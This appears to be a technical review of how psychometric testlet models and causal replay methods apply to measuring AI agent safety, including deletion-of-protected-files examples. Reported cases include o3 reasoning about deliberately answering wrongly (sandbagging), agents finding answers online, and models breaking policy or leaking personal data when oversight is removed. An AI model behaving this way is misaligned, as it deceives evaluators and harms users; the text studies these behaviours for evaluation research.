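In this model, an answer to item j provides information a_j²P_j(1−P_j) about θ. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, according to the primer that Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, provide for designers of work tests. Adding up the information in this way requires local independence, which means that for a fixed θ

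P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ).

A language model may not meet this condition even if it answers each question in a new session and remembers nothing from the last one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains why. Two items can depend on something they share besides the trait, such as a passage or a trick that solves both. Success on one then helps to predict success on the other, even for someone who knows θ.

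### Several questions on one passage

A student who keeps bees will probably do better on every question about a beekeeping passage than their general reading ability predicts. A group of related items like these questions is called a testlet, a name Wainer and Kiely proposed in 1987. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007), in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?*, add that it gets harder to ask anything new about a 250-word passage as questions accumulate, so we learn less about the reader from each extra question.

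They also describe what happened when the developers of a US military entrance test tried to avoid the problem. The old version had passages of about 300 words with five questions each. The developers shortened the passages to about 120 words and asked one question about each. Scores on the new section correlated at only 0.38 with scores on the old one, whereas the median for the other sections was 0.72. The new questions no longer depended on each other, but they measured something different. An agent tester who replaced each long scenario with a single isolated decision would run the same risk.

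Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, kept the passages and changed the model. In the notation that Luo (2018), in *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, uses, test taker i answers item j of testlet d correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j − γ_id))).

The new term γ_id acts as extra difficulty for one test taker on one testlet. The beekeeper has a negative γ on the beekeeping passage, and a reader confused by the topic has a positive one. The values of γ average zero over test takers, and their variance σ²_γ measures how strongly the answers within a testlet depend on each other. If this variance is zero, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model. Simulation studies often set σ²_γ between 0.25 and 1, on a scale where θ has a variance of 1.

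The variance of testlet effects has to be estimated from data because it differs between tests. *A General Bayesian Model for Testlets* (Wang, Bradlow and Wainer, 2002) found significant testlet effects in a test of computer skills but not in a test of spoken English.

In the testlet model, the discrimination a_j multiplies both θ and γ, so an item that depends strongly on the general trait must also depend strongly on the testlet effect. The *bifactor model* removes this restriction by giving each item one discrimination for the general trait and another for the testlet. In an agent test, a step where the agent reads the keep list might depend strongly on its general caution but not at all on misleading file names that appear later. Only the bifactor model can represent such a step, but it needs an extra parameter for every item.

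A simpler option is to score the testlet as one *graded item*, for instance by the number of correct answers out of five. The model then has a threshold for each extra point instead of a curve for each question. Wainer and colleagues base this on Rosenbaum's 1988 theorem that a single trait can still explain testlet scores when the answers within each testlet are dependent. An episode-level safety score uses the same idea. The drawback of a single testlet score is that it doesn't show which items the test taker got wrong.

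### What happens when analysts ignore testlets

Bradlow and colleagues found that a model without testlet effects overstates how precisely it measures the trait. The error grows with the variance of γ and depends on how the test groups its items. An adaptive test chooses each question based on earlier answers and stops once the standard error is small enough, so overstated precision can end it too early. Bradlow and colleagues checked their own model by simulating 1,000 people taking a 60-item test in which half of the items belonged to testlets. Luo reports that the model recovered the traits and item parameters accurately, although the simulation used only one data set per condition.

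Li (2009) reviews this literature in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis* and reports that longer testlets worsen the overstatement and that estimates of item difficulty and discrimination can also be biased. The reviewed studies, including DeMars (2006), found that models with testlet effects fitted such data well and had little bias.

*Application of a General Polytomous Testlet Model to the Reading Section* (Li, Li and Wang, 2010) shows the size of the problem most clearly. Li, Li and Wang analysed six versions of an English-language test, each with three passages, 13 or 14 questions per passage and a sample of 2,000 test takers. They calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of variance that reflects real differences between people, first treating each question as a separate unit and then treating each passage as one unit.

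| Data | Reliability by question | Reliability by passage | Implied increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six real tests | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 8% to 14% |
| Simulation, small testlet effects (average) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 18% |
| Simulation, larger testlet effects (average) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 53% |

The last column follows from the standard error of a score being proportional to √(1 − reliability). When reliability falls by a few hundredths, the standard error therefore grows by a larger proportion.

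Item parameters were affected much less. On the real tests, difficulty estimates from models with and without testlet effects correlated at 0.998 on average, and discrimination estimates at 0.989. A tester who only wants to rank steps by difficulty could probably use the simpler model, but would still need to correct the error bars.

The usual statistics for comparing models did not reliably show whether the correction was needed. On two of the six tests, the model without testlet effects did better on every criterion, even though reliability fell by 3.8% and 4.9% when the researchers scored by passage. They explain that the testlet model's improvement in fit was too small to justify its many parameters. A simpler model, with one trait per passage and correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between the traits, fitted most of the tests best.

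Agent tests could easily have larger testlet effects than these. Exam writers try to keep one question from giving away the answer to another, whereas the steps of an agent's episode build on each other by design.

Li's dissertation describes a simpler alternative to fitting a testlet model. The analyst fits the ordinary model, then enlarges the standard errors by a design effect calculated from the variances between and within testlets. In simulations, this brought the standard errors to an appropriate level.

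### Agents as test takers

A tester can apply the testlet model to agent safety by treating each agent as a test taker, each scenario as a testlet and each checked step as an item. An agent here means a language model together with its tools and instructions, so the same language model with two sets of instructions counts as two test takers.

Testlet models need the same items for every agent, which is harder to arrange than in an exam. One agent's twelfth command may delete a backup while another's lists a folder. A checkpoint that every agent should reach, such as what it does with a particular file on the keep list, is a better item than the twelfth command.

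With repeated runs, the log-odds of a safe outcome at checkpoint j in run r of scenario s are

a_j(θ_i − b_j − γ_is − η_isr).

The difficulty b_j is the same for all agents, so a file name that misleads every agent equally raises b_j but does not change γ_is. The term γ_is is specific to one agent on one scenario and stays the same in every run. For example, the agent may tend to misread a certain folder layout. The last term, η_isr, is specific to a single run, in which an early chance decision may have changed what the agent did afterward.

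In an exam, each student normally reads a passage only once, so γ and η cannot be separated. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) separates similar terms for students who take many reading tests over time. Its model has one effect for each test, which includes the student's understanding of the article, and another for each day, which covers health and mood. An agent tester can separate γ from η by running each scenario several times.

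However, repeated runs do not separate γ from difficulty. The invented test has only one agent, so its two bad scenarios could be hard for every agent or only for this one. The variance between scenarios, B, includes both γ and difficulty. The tester would have to run other agents on the same scenarios to separate them.

Evidence from tests of people suggests that γ will matter. Peh and colleagues call the large interaction between person and task the most important empirical result on performance assessments, in which people carry out realistic tasks. Someone's performance on one such task only weakly predicts their performance on another.

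#### A worked example

A hypothetical test has four file-store scenarios, each with five listed files that the agent has to deal with, for a total of 20 items. For simplicity, every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and each agent runs each scenario once. Agent A deletes all five listed files in one scenario and none in the others. Agent B also deletes five listed files, two in one scenario and one in each of the other three.

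Without a testlet effect, the estimate of θ depends only on how many files the agent kept. Both agents kept 15 of 20, so both get θ = log(15/5) = 1.10, with a standard error of 1/√(20 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.52.

Now suppose earlier tests of many agents have shown that γ has a variance of 1. For each scenario, the analyst calculates the probability of the observed results at every possible value of γ and averages these probabilities over the normal distribution of γ. The estimate is the θ that maximizes the product of the four averages.

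| Model | Agent A (standard error) | Agent B (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent items | 1.10 (0.52) | 1.10 (0.52) |
| Testlet model, variance of γ = 1 | 1.47 (0.81) | 1.24 (0.75) |
| One pass or fail per scenario | 1.10 (1.15) | No finite estimate |

The testlet model raises the standard errors by about 50%. The estimates also rise, partly because θ is now the log-odds of keeping a file in a typical scenario, where γ is zero. Agent A's estimate implies that it keeps 77% of listed files on average across scenarios, close to the observed 75%.

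Agent A also gets a higher estimate than agent B, although both lost five files. The model attributes most of A's deletions to a bad match between the agent and one scenario, where the most likely value of γ is about 1.9. The difference between the agents is well within the error, but its direction matters for safety because a testlet model partly discounts a serious failure that is confined to one scenario. That is reasonable if the tester wants to know how the agent behaves in typical scenarios. A tester who wants to know how often it causes harm should calculate the predicted share of unsafe episodes from θ, the difficulties and the variance of γ, rather than use θ alone.

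The bottom row of the table uses a different scale, the log-odds of a clean scenario. Agent A passes three of four scenarios, while agent B passes none, so B's estimate has no lower limit. On this measure, A looks far safer than B.

### Item response models of AI systems

No one appears to have used a testlet model to analyse a published agent safety test. Researchers have applied related models to single replies, coding agents and language models that grade homework.

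*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fits the two-parameter model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks contain single prompts, such as harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. After the researchers removed prompts that did not distinguish between models, 5,067 remained.

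The fitted model can be used to shorten tests. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts gave score estimates with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. With 50 prompts, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

Another use is to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. The researchers told models to be extra cautious on some prompts, then looked for answer patterns that were improbable given each model's estimated θ. This method caught at least 80% of the cases of selective caution in every variant, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

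Their main analysis has no testlet term. It treats each prompt as a separate item, even though many prompts concern the same kind of harm. It also has only one response per prompt, so it cannot separate a model's lasting weakness on a prompt from chance. Dependence between related prompts would make standard errors too small and make strings of related failures look more suspicious than they are. The researchers limit the second problem by setting the alarm threshold from the scores of real models.

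An adaptive agent test would have to select whole scenarios rather than individual steps, because each step exists only after the earlier ones have run. Wainer and colleagues similarly recommend that adaptive exams select whole testlets.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) studied how much of a coding agent's ability comes from the language model and how much from the scaffold, the software around it. Bulut modeled ability as the sum of three random effects, for the language model, the scaffold and the particular pair. An earlier paper, *Agent psychometrics* (2026), used only the first two.

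On 166 public runs of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the specific pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so those data can hardly separate model effects from scaffold effects. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, with a wide interval of 54% to 93% for the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has more overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. In both cases the pairing term improved the fit significantly, so the earlier paper's simple sum of model and scaffold effects is a good approximation but not exact.

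Bulut avoids dependence between steps by scoring each SWE-bench task once, as solved or unsolved. Terminal-Bench has about five attempts per task, so dependence is again a concern. The analysis counts the successes and treats the attempts as independent given the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. It has no term for an agent that is consistently better or worse at a particular task than expected from these. That term would be γ, with the task as the testlet and the attempts as its items. If such differences exist, the standard errors are too small. An analyst could estimate the differences from the repeated attempts.

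*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published use of a testlet model for AI systems. In the study, 17 open-weight language models graded students' short answers to science questions. Each model is a test taker, each student answer is an item, and all answers to the same question form a testlet. For each question, the 17 models' testlet terms average zero, so they cannot absorb the question's difficulty.

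Cong and colleagues fix in advance how strongly the fitting procedure pulls the testlet effects towards zero, rather than estimating how large the effects are. The strength they chose corresponds to assuming a variance of 0.2. An agent tester who copied this method would be assuming how much steps depend on each other instead of estimating it.

### Where the testlet model fits agents badly

The random effect in the standard testlet model does not depend on the order of the responses. The *SCORIGHT manual*, which documents a program for fitting the model, describes this effect as common to all of a person's responses within a testlet. The effect can therefore represent a common cause, such as misleading file names, but it cannot represent carry-over from one step to the next.

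An analyst could easily miss this in the invented test. A model that assigns high difficulty to steps 12 to 16 and a large γ to the two bad scenarios could fit the logs almost perfectly, even if the first deletion had led to the other four. It would then wrongly predict that blocking the first deletion would not change the risk to the other four files.

Carry-over also occurs in exams. Wainer and colleagues give the example of a question that mentions "Carbon dioxide (CO2)", followed by one that asks for the symbol for carbon dioxide. A question's position also affects its difficulty. In one study they cite, nine of 15 analogy questions changed significantly in difficulty when researchers placed the same 15 in seven different tests. Exam boards limit the harm by giving everyone the same questions in the same order, so that any hint helps all candidates equally. Testers cannot rely on this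 with an agent, because it chooses the order of its own steps.

The model also assumes that dependence is positive, because it represents dependence as a variance, which cannot be negative. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke list this as a disadvantage in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*. If an agent copies a password exactly once in every episode, its steps are negatively dependent, because a violation at one step rules out a violation at the others. A testlet model can at best set the variance to zero for such an agent.

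#### Steps that never happen

In a timed exam, a student who runs out of time at question 30 also leaves questions 31 to 40 blank. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) notes that this creates dependence among all the missing answers. Agents leave similar gaps whenever they finish early, refuse or give up.

An analyst can leave the scores for unreached steps blank if the recorded steps fully explain why the agent stopped, for example because the test ends every episode at the first violation. This doesn't work if the agent stopped for a reason the scores don't show, such as noticing that the next folder looked dangerous. SWE-bench counts unattempted tasks as unsolved, which is reasonable for a test of ability. In a safety test, filling in the missing scores is no better than leaving them blank, because counting unreached steps as violations would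 penalize agents for sensible refusals, and counting them as safe would reward agents that do nothing.

#### Few test takers and many items

Exam boards have thousands of test takers for each question, while an agent tester may have ten or twenty agents and hundreds of checkpoints. Luo tested the testlet model with 500 to 2,000 simulated test takers, and some estimation methods still failed to converge when the sample and the testlet variance were both small.

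Even 192 language models are a small sample by this standard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another. When they added prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

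Traits are easier to estimate than item parameters because each test taker answers many items. Cong and colleagues simulated data from their fitted model and then refitted the model to those data. The estimated abilities of the 17 graders had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the true values, compared with about 0.90 for the difficulty of the student answers. Difficulty estimates from two separate halves of the graders had a correlation of about 0.79 with each other. Cong and colleagues did not report how well the model recovered the testlet effects, each of which depends on one grader's results on one question.

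Safety data make this even harder. If no agent breaks the rule at a checkpoint, that checkpoint provides no information about how agents differ, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items. In the invented test, this would remove 15 of the 20 steps. Agents built on the same language model also resemble each other, so twenty of them may provide less information than twenty unrelated agents.

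#### More than one trait

Using a single θ means assuming that agents differ along one scale of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating each model's trait on each benchmark and looking for common factors. One factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variance. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

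One end of the first factor can be called safer only if the tester ignores one of the three benchmarks. Models that did better on the two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on the test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging the three benchmarks would hide this trade-off.

Agents that use tools may also differ in other traits, such as how carefully they check before deleting something. If the tester leaves such a trait out of the model, it will appear as testlet effects. An agent that is careless with files would have a high γ in every scenario that involves deletion. The testlet model assumes that γ values are unrelated across scenarios, so it would treat this general weakness as several unrelated weaknesses and again underestimate the error.

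### Letting one step depend on the last

In an *antedependence model*, each answer can depend on one or more earlier answers. *Bayesian Modeling of Local Item Dependence in IRT Testlet Data* (2026) develops models of this type for testlets in educational tests. A simple version for agents would add a term for the previous step, so that the log-odds of a safe step t become

a_t(θ − b_t − γ) − φv_{t−1},

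where v_{t−1} is 1 if the previous step was a violation and 0 otherwise. The parameter φ measures carry-over. If φ is 3, a step that would be safe 95% of the time is safe only 49% of the time after a violation.

Such a model needs both γ and φ. If the analyst leaves out γ, the fitted φ will be large whenever violations cluster in the same scenarios, whatever the reason. Even with both terms, the data must vary enough to separate them. The invented test lacks that variation because every run of the two bad scenarios has violations at the same steps.

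Some models represent dependence between items as a network instead. In a Markov random field, lines connect dependent items, and the analyst does not need to know in advance which items belong together (*Item Response Theory*, 2021). This could reveal unexpected connections between steps, but the lines have no direction, so they would not show which of two linked steps influenced the other.

*Sequential models* break an episode into decisions that each depend on the outcome of the previous one. The simplest gives each agent its own trait in the hazard regression. It excludes everything after the first violation, so it requires no explanation of why four more deletions followed the first.

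A *tree model* can represent several kinds of decision. In the file store, the first branch could be whether the agent opens the folder of old backups, the second whether it checks the keep list before deleting anything there, and the third whether it deletes a listed file. Each branch has its own difficulty and can have its own trait, which helps if caution and accuracy are separate qualities. If an agent never opens the folder, the later branches do not apply, so the analyst does not have to fill in missing results for them.

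Trees can also distinguish agents that have the same violation rate. Suppose one agent opens the folder in 80 of 200 episodes, fails to check the keep list in 40 of those, and deletes a listed file in 8 of the 40. Another opens the folder in only 10 of 200 episodes, never checks the list, and deletes a listed file in 8 of those 10. Both have a violation rate of 4%, but the second agent is much more dangerous once it is in the folder, and a company whose work often involves old backups should avoid it.

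This detail leaves smaller samples, with only ten episodes showing how the second agent behaves inside the folder. The episodes that reach a late branch are also a selected group, which can distort estimates there just as it distorts late hazards. The tester also has to choose the branches in advance, which is practical for a file store with a known trap but much harder when agents can approach a job in many ways.

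## Finding the step that mattered

The first violation in the file-store episode comes at step 12, but the mistake behind it may have come earlier. The agent had to decide that the old backups were duplicates before it deleted one. A developer who wants to fix the agent needs to find that decision and learn whether the other four deletions were new decisions or followed from the first.

Researchers look for the steps that mattered by reading logs, by having a language model label every step, by starting several agents from the same point in a trajectory, or by re-running one agent many times from successive points. Reading logs requires the fewest resources, and re-running one agent from successive points gives the strongest evidence about causes.

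### Reading the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined runs of 13 agents on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had language models compare the logs with the reference answers, and then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the tasks were flawed. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated user, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

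The two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the score. Only the check by hand justifies removing them. A search that starts from failures is less likely to find tasks that agents wrongly pass, and those tasks matter more in a safety test.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated user pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but users got an improper credit, refund or upgrade from GPT-4 Turbo about four times as often.

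Kirgis and colleagues collect similar cases from other evaluators. Agents in hacking tests found the answers in online blogs, which inflated their scores. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would be penalized. A grader that saw only the answers could not have distinguished deliberate errors from a lack of knowledge.

A few confirmed incidents prove that an agent sometimes deletes data, but they do not show which earlier step caused the deletion. Kirgis and colleagues advise against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment or something close to one.

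#### Safe or lucky

Reading the log can show that an episode was safe only by luck. In the tree example from the previous section, the first agent failed to check the keep list in 40 episodes and deleted a listed file in 8 of them. The other 32 episodes passed only because the agent happened not to pick a listed file.

*AgentLens* looks for lucky passes among coding agents, which are runs where the final code passes its tests despite a poor process, such as blind retries or a fix that the agent never checked. It merges at least five successful runs of a task into a map of known good paths, then scores other runs by how closely they follow the map and how orderly their work is. Of 1,136 passing runs, 10.7% counted as lucky, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third of eight models by pass rate but sixth by the quality of its passing runs.

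This score measures resemblance to other successful runs, not chance. *AgentLens* classes 15 of the 122 lucky runs as valid but unusual solutions. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) defines a score closer to luck in the ordinary sense. The method searches the trajectories an agent is reasonably likely to produce and calculates what share of their total probability belongs to safe ones. An agent can pass its one recorded run and still score badly if many of the other likely trajectories are unsafe.

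### Labels for single steps

Most teams can't read thousands of logs, so they ask a language model to judge each step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong, and two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. The tasks test capability rather than safety, although a step that breaks a policy counts as wrong.

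The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The two models whose errors the researchers examined in detail labelled steps correct too often. They had most trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that turns up nothing useful, because it often becomes clear only later whether such a step helped. A safety tester who relies on a model with this bias will miss violations and report a pass rate that is too high.

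The labels are dependent by design, because after a wrong step the experts also marked every later step that relied on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. This rule would partly explain any tendency for wrong steps to follow wrong steps in these data. Even without the rule, a judge that reads the earlier steps can carry a misreading from one label to the next, so its errors may not cancel out over a long episode. Researchers should therefore resample whole episodes when they estimate a judge's accuracy. Human labels of single turns can also be unreliable, as in *DistressBench*.

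The share of correct steps is a poor basis for comparing agents. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents that produced the trajectories, but a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before making more mistakes.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) labels two turns in each of 1,139 synthetic trajectories. One is the earliest sign of danger, such as a notice that some files are critical assets. The other is the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm, such as a command to delete those files without confirmation. Two language models labelled the trajectories, with agreement of κ = 0.756, and people then checked the results. The generator was told to include both turns, so they are probably easier to find than in a real log.

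Judges also do better when they can see what follows the first risky action. In *HINTBench* (2026), the best model had an F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, of 80.34 on complete trajectories but 64.43 when the unsafe ones ended right after that action. A judge that works well on finished logs may therefore be much less useful for stopping an agent in time.

### Starting every agent from the same point

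A tester can cut a recorded trajectory just before a dangerous decision and ask several agents to continue from that prefix. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) did this in *AURA-Eval* with 157 trajectories in which ordinary requests lead to risk without an attacker. They cut each trajectory where the risk first appears and, in 54 cases, also just before the risky action. They then edited the prefixes to change one feature at a time, such as how many people the action affects. This gave 1,249 items. Each of 20 models produced one thought and one action per item, and a panel of three language models judged the responses.

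Models acted unsafely more often on items that left no safe way to do what the user asked. Frontier models acted unsafely on 27% to 40% of these items, compared with 5% to 7% of items that had a safe option. For other general open-weight models, the ranges were 58% to 83% and 12% to 22%. Because about eight items come from each source trajectory, Shang and colleagues resampled source trajectories to compute their intervals. The gap was clearly above zero for every model.

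Removing human oversight had the largest effect of any single change. Models that had not shared customers' personal data did so once the user had approved it in advance and was no longer available. Of 86 cases in which a model was safe on the original item, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe without oversight. Because the researchers selected cases with a safe result, some might have become unsafe on a second run of the original item. But when they increased the scale of the action instead, only 14 of 78 safe cases (17.9%) became unsafe, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect. The exact rates are less certain, because in a validation study with five judges, the panel agreed with people on the safety of 66 of 84 actions.

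Fixed prefixes give every agent the same decision, even agents that would rarely have reached it. This provides the shared items that a testlet model needs, and it removes the selection that distorts late steps. What a fixed prefix leaves out is the agent's own path to the danger. The chance of a violation at a given decision point is

P(agent reaches the point) × P(violation, given that it does),

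and a prefix test measures only the second factor. In the tree example, a test that started both agents inside the backup folder would find violation rates of 10% and 80%, although both rates are 4% over full episodes.

The second factor may also be wrong for the agent under test, because the prefix consists of someone else's words and actions. Tian and colleagues' experiment with look-alike files showed that an agent's own earlier decisions can strongly affect a later one. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures the next decision and not how problems compound over a full run. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) collects wrong actions for testing judges, both by sampling single actions along a fixed correct path and by letting agents run freely. It describes the free runs as more realistic but harder to analyse.

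### Re-running from successive prefixes

Let r_t be the chance of a bad outcome if the agent continues from the prefix that ends after step t. In a safety test, a bad outcome is an episode with at least one violation, and r₀ is the scenario's violation rate. In an episode that turns out badly, the risk starts at r₀ and ends at 1, so its step-to-step changes add up to 1 − r₀.

In an example file-store scenario, 30% of runs lose a listed file. In one of these runs, the risk of loss rises from 30% to 90% at step 9, when the agent writes that the backups are duplicates, and reaches 100% at step 12, when the agent makes its first deletion. Step 9 therefore accounts for 60 of the 70 points, even though the agent deletes nothing at that step.

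Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimated such curves for coding agents, with a failed task as the bad outcome. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Replay the recorded commands of a failed run and save the environment at the start, after every fifth step up to step 50, and after every tenth step from then on. Discard the run if anything differs from the record.
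2. From each saved point, give the agent the recorded history and let it finish eight times, with new random seeds and only the steps that remain.
3. Use the share of bad outcomes at each point as the estimate of r_t.
4. If the risk rises by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, test the point halfway between them. Continue in the half with the larger rise until a single step remains.
5. Increase the number of runs to 32 on both sides of the largest rise.

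A further stage finds the point of no return, after which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 15%.

The method requires a lot of computation. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, about 55 of which served only to check judges' labels. Without those checks, a curve takes about 276 continuations, so the eight unsafe episodes in the invented test would need about 2,200, compared with 200 episodes in the test itself. Shorter episodes would need fewer continuations because they have fewer points to check.

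With K continuations from each of two prefixes a and b, the difference in risk has standard error

SE = √[ r_a(1−r_a)/K + r_b(1−r_b)/K ].

The naive formula is correct here because every continuation starts from the same restored state with a new seed. For a rise from 50% to 80%, the standard error is 0.23 with 8 runs per prefix and 0.11 with 32. Even with 32 runs, the 95% interval for the rise is about 8 to 52 points. Rare violations are much harder to trace. A rise from 4% to 8% is twice its standard error only with about 280 runs per prefix.

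Picking the largest of many noisy rises also exaggerates its size. Shen and colleagues analysed 47 trajectories and chose one rise in each for extra runs. In 34 of them, the chosen rise then shrank so much that another rise, which had no extra runs, became the largest. When they simulated the procedure on their measured curves, it found the exact step in 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%.

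#### What the curves show about judges

Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success before and after 95 of the marked steps, and it did not fall at 64 of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The measurements could have missed small losses because some used as few as 16 runs on each side of a step, but large losses were clearly uncommon.

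Shen and colleagues conclude that such labels are neither causes nor consistently symptoms. However, r_t compares a step with what the same agent usually does at that point. If an agent almost never checks the keep list, skipping the check hardly changes the risk, because a new run would probably skip it too. A judge would still be right to call that step a mistake, and a developer to fix it.

For the same reason, the method could not find a step that mattered in the invented test. Every run of the two bad scenarios contains a violation and no run of the others does, so the estimated risk is 100% or 0% from the start. Shen and colleagues likewise had to select tasks with mixed results, and only 21 of their 150 tasks had between two and six successes in eight runs.

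The number of steps left also affects the curve. A coding agent with few steps left is more likely to fail, so the step limit may cause part of a late rise in risk. In a safety test, having fewer steps left lowers the risk because the agent has less time to break a rule.

### New decisions or consequences

After the first deletion, r_t is 100% by definition, so it cannot show whether the other four deletions depend on the first. To test that, the tester needs to run the carry-over experiment described earlier, which means changing the recorded action at step 12, letting the agent continue, and counting the later violations.

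*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a general scheme for experiments like this one, with five ways to intervene on a step. The basic one resamples the agent's action and lets the run continue. The paper uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that interact, averaging each step's contribution over different orders of adding the steps.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how drawing an action again can mislead, using an artificial run with four steps, each scored 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect. Step 2 retrieves a piece of information at random, and step 4 acts on it correctly 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the recorded run both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

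| Step | Fall in outcome if the run restarts at this step | Change in expected outcome between the prefixes before and after the step | Fall if later random draws stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 (no effect) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (acts on step 2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Restarting at step 1 also redraws step 2, so step 1 appears as important as the retrieval even though it has no effect. Comparing neighbouring prefixes, as Shen and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The middle column shows the results of that comparison, derived from Mahale's equations. Mahale instead proposes reusing the same random draws for the later steps, so that an outcome changes only if the new action changes it.

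A step can score zero under this method even if it had an effect. In the 10% of runs where step 4 does the opposite of what the retrieved information implies, the direct effect of step 2 and its effect through step 4 cancel exactly. A step also scores zero if the agent takes the same action every time, since drawing it again changes nothing. Mahale recommends reporting, alongside every effect, how often the new action differs from the old one.

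To separate direct from indirect effects, the analyst changes one action and holds all later actions at their recorded values. In this example, the retrieval has an effect of 0.50, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.25 passes through step 4. The held actions can be unrealistic after the change. For example, if the agent had skipped the first file, it might never have issued the next four commands.

These methods require more detailed records than most tests keep. A run may not be reproducible even with the sampling temperature set to zero, because server load can change a model's output. Mahale cites a test in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. Mahale planned an experiment on a working system but could not run it, so the results come from constructed examples.

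### Does one early step decide the outcome?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how agents fail. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) concluded that agents gradually drift away from a successful path, and that no single early mistake decides the result. Shen and colleagues reported that the most damaging step typically comes 28% of the way through a run. Both studied failure to complete a task, not safety violations.

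| | Lee | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 tasks with office, web and data tools | Repairs to software |
| Typical length | About 20 turns | About 61 steps |
| Comparison | Successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task | Continuations of 47 failed runs of one agent |
| Measure | Overlap with the tools that successful runs use | Chance of success from each prefix |
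| Finding | No clear gap in the first half | Largest loss at 28% of the run (median) |

Lee defines a task's *canonical path* as the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the set. Across 488 model-task pairs with mixed results, adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. In the subset Lee followed over time, the gap was −0.002 after 10% of the run, 0.012 after 50% and 0.039 at the end.

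The gap at the halfway point was not statistically significant, but its interval reached 0.026, two-thirds of the final gap. Lee's measure also records only tool names, so it cannot distinguish an agent that reads the wrong file and misdiagnoses the fault from one that reads the right file. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the steps they identified as most damaging were ordinary reads of this kind, and in 35 of 47 runs the most damaging step came at or before the agent's first edit. Lee's measure would miss most such steps.

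Averaging can also hide sudden turns. If each failed run leaves the path abruptly but at a different point, the average gap still grows gradually. Lee's example shows a sudden turn, with a successful run that takes six steps. The failed run makes the same first five calls, chooses a different tool at step 6 and then makes 32 more calls off the path, so it diverges about 16% of the way through.

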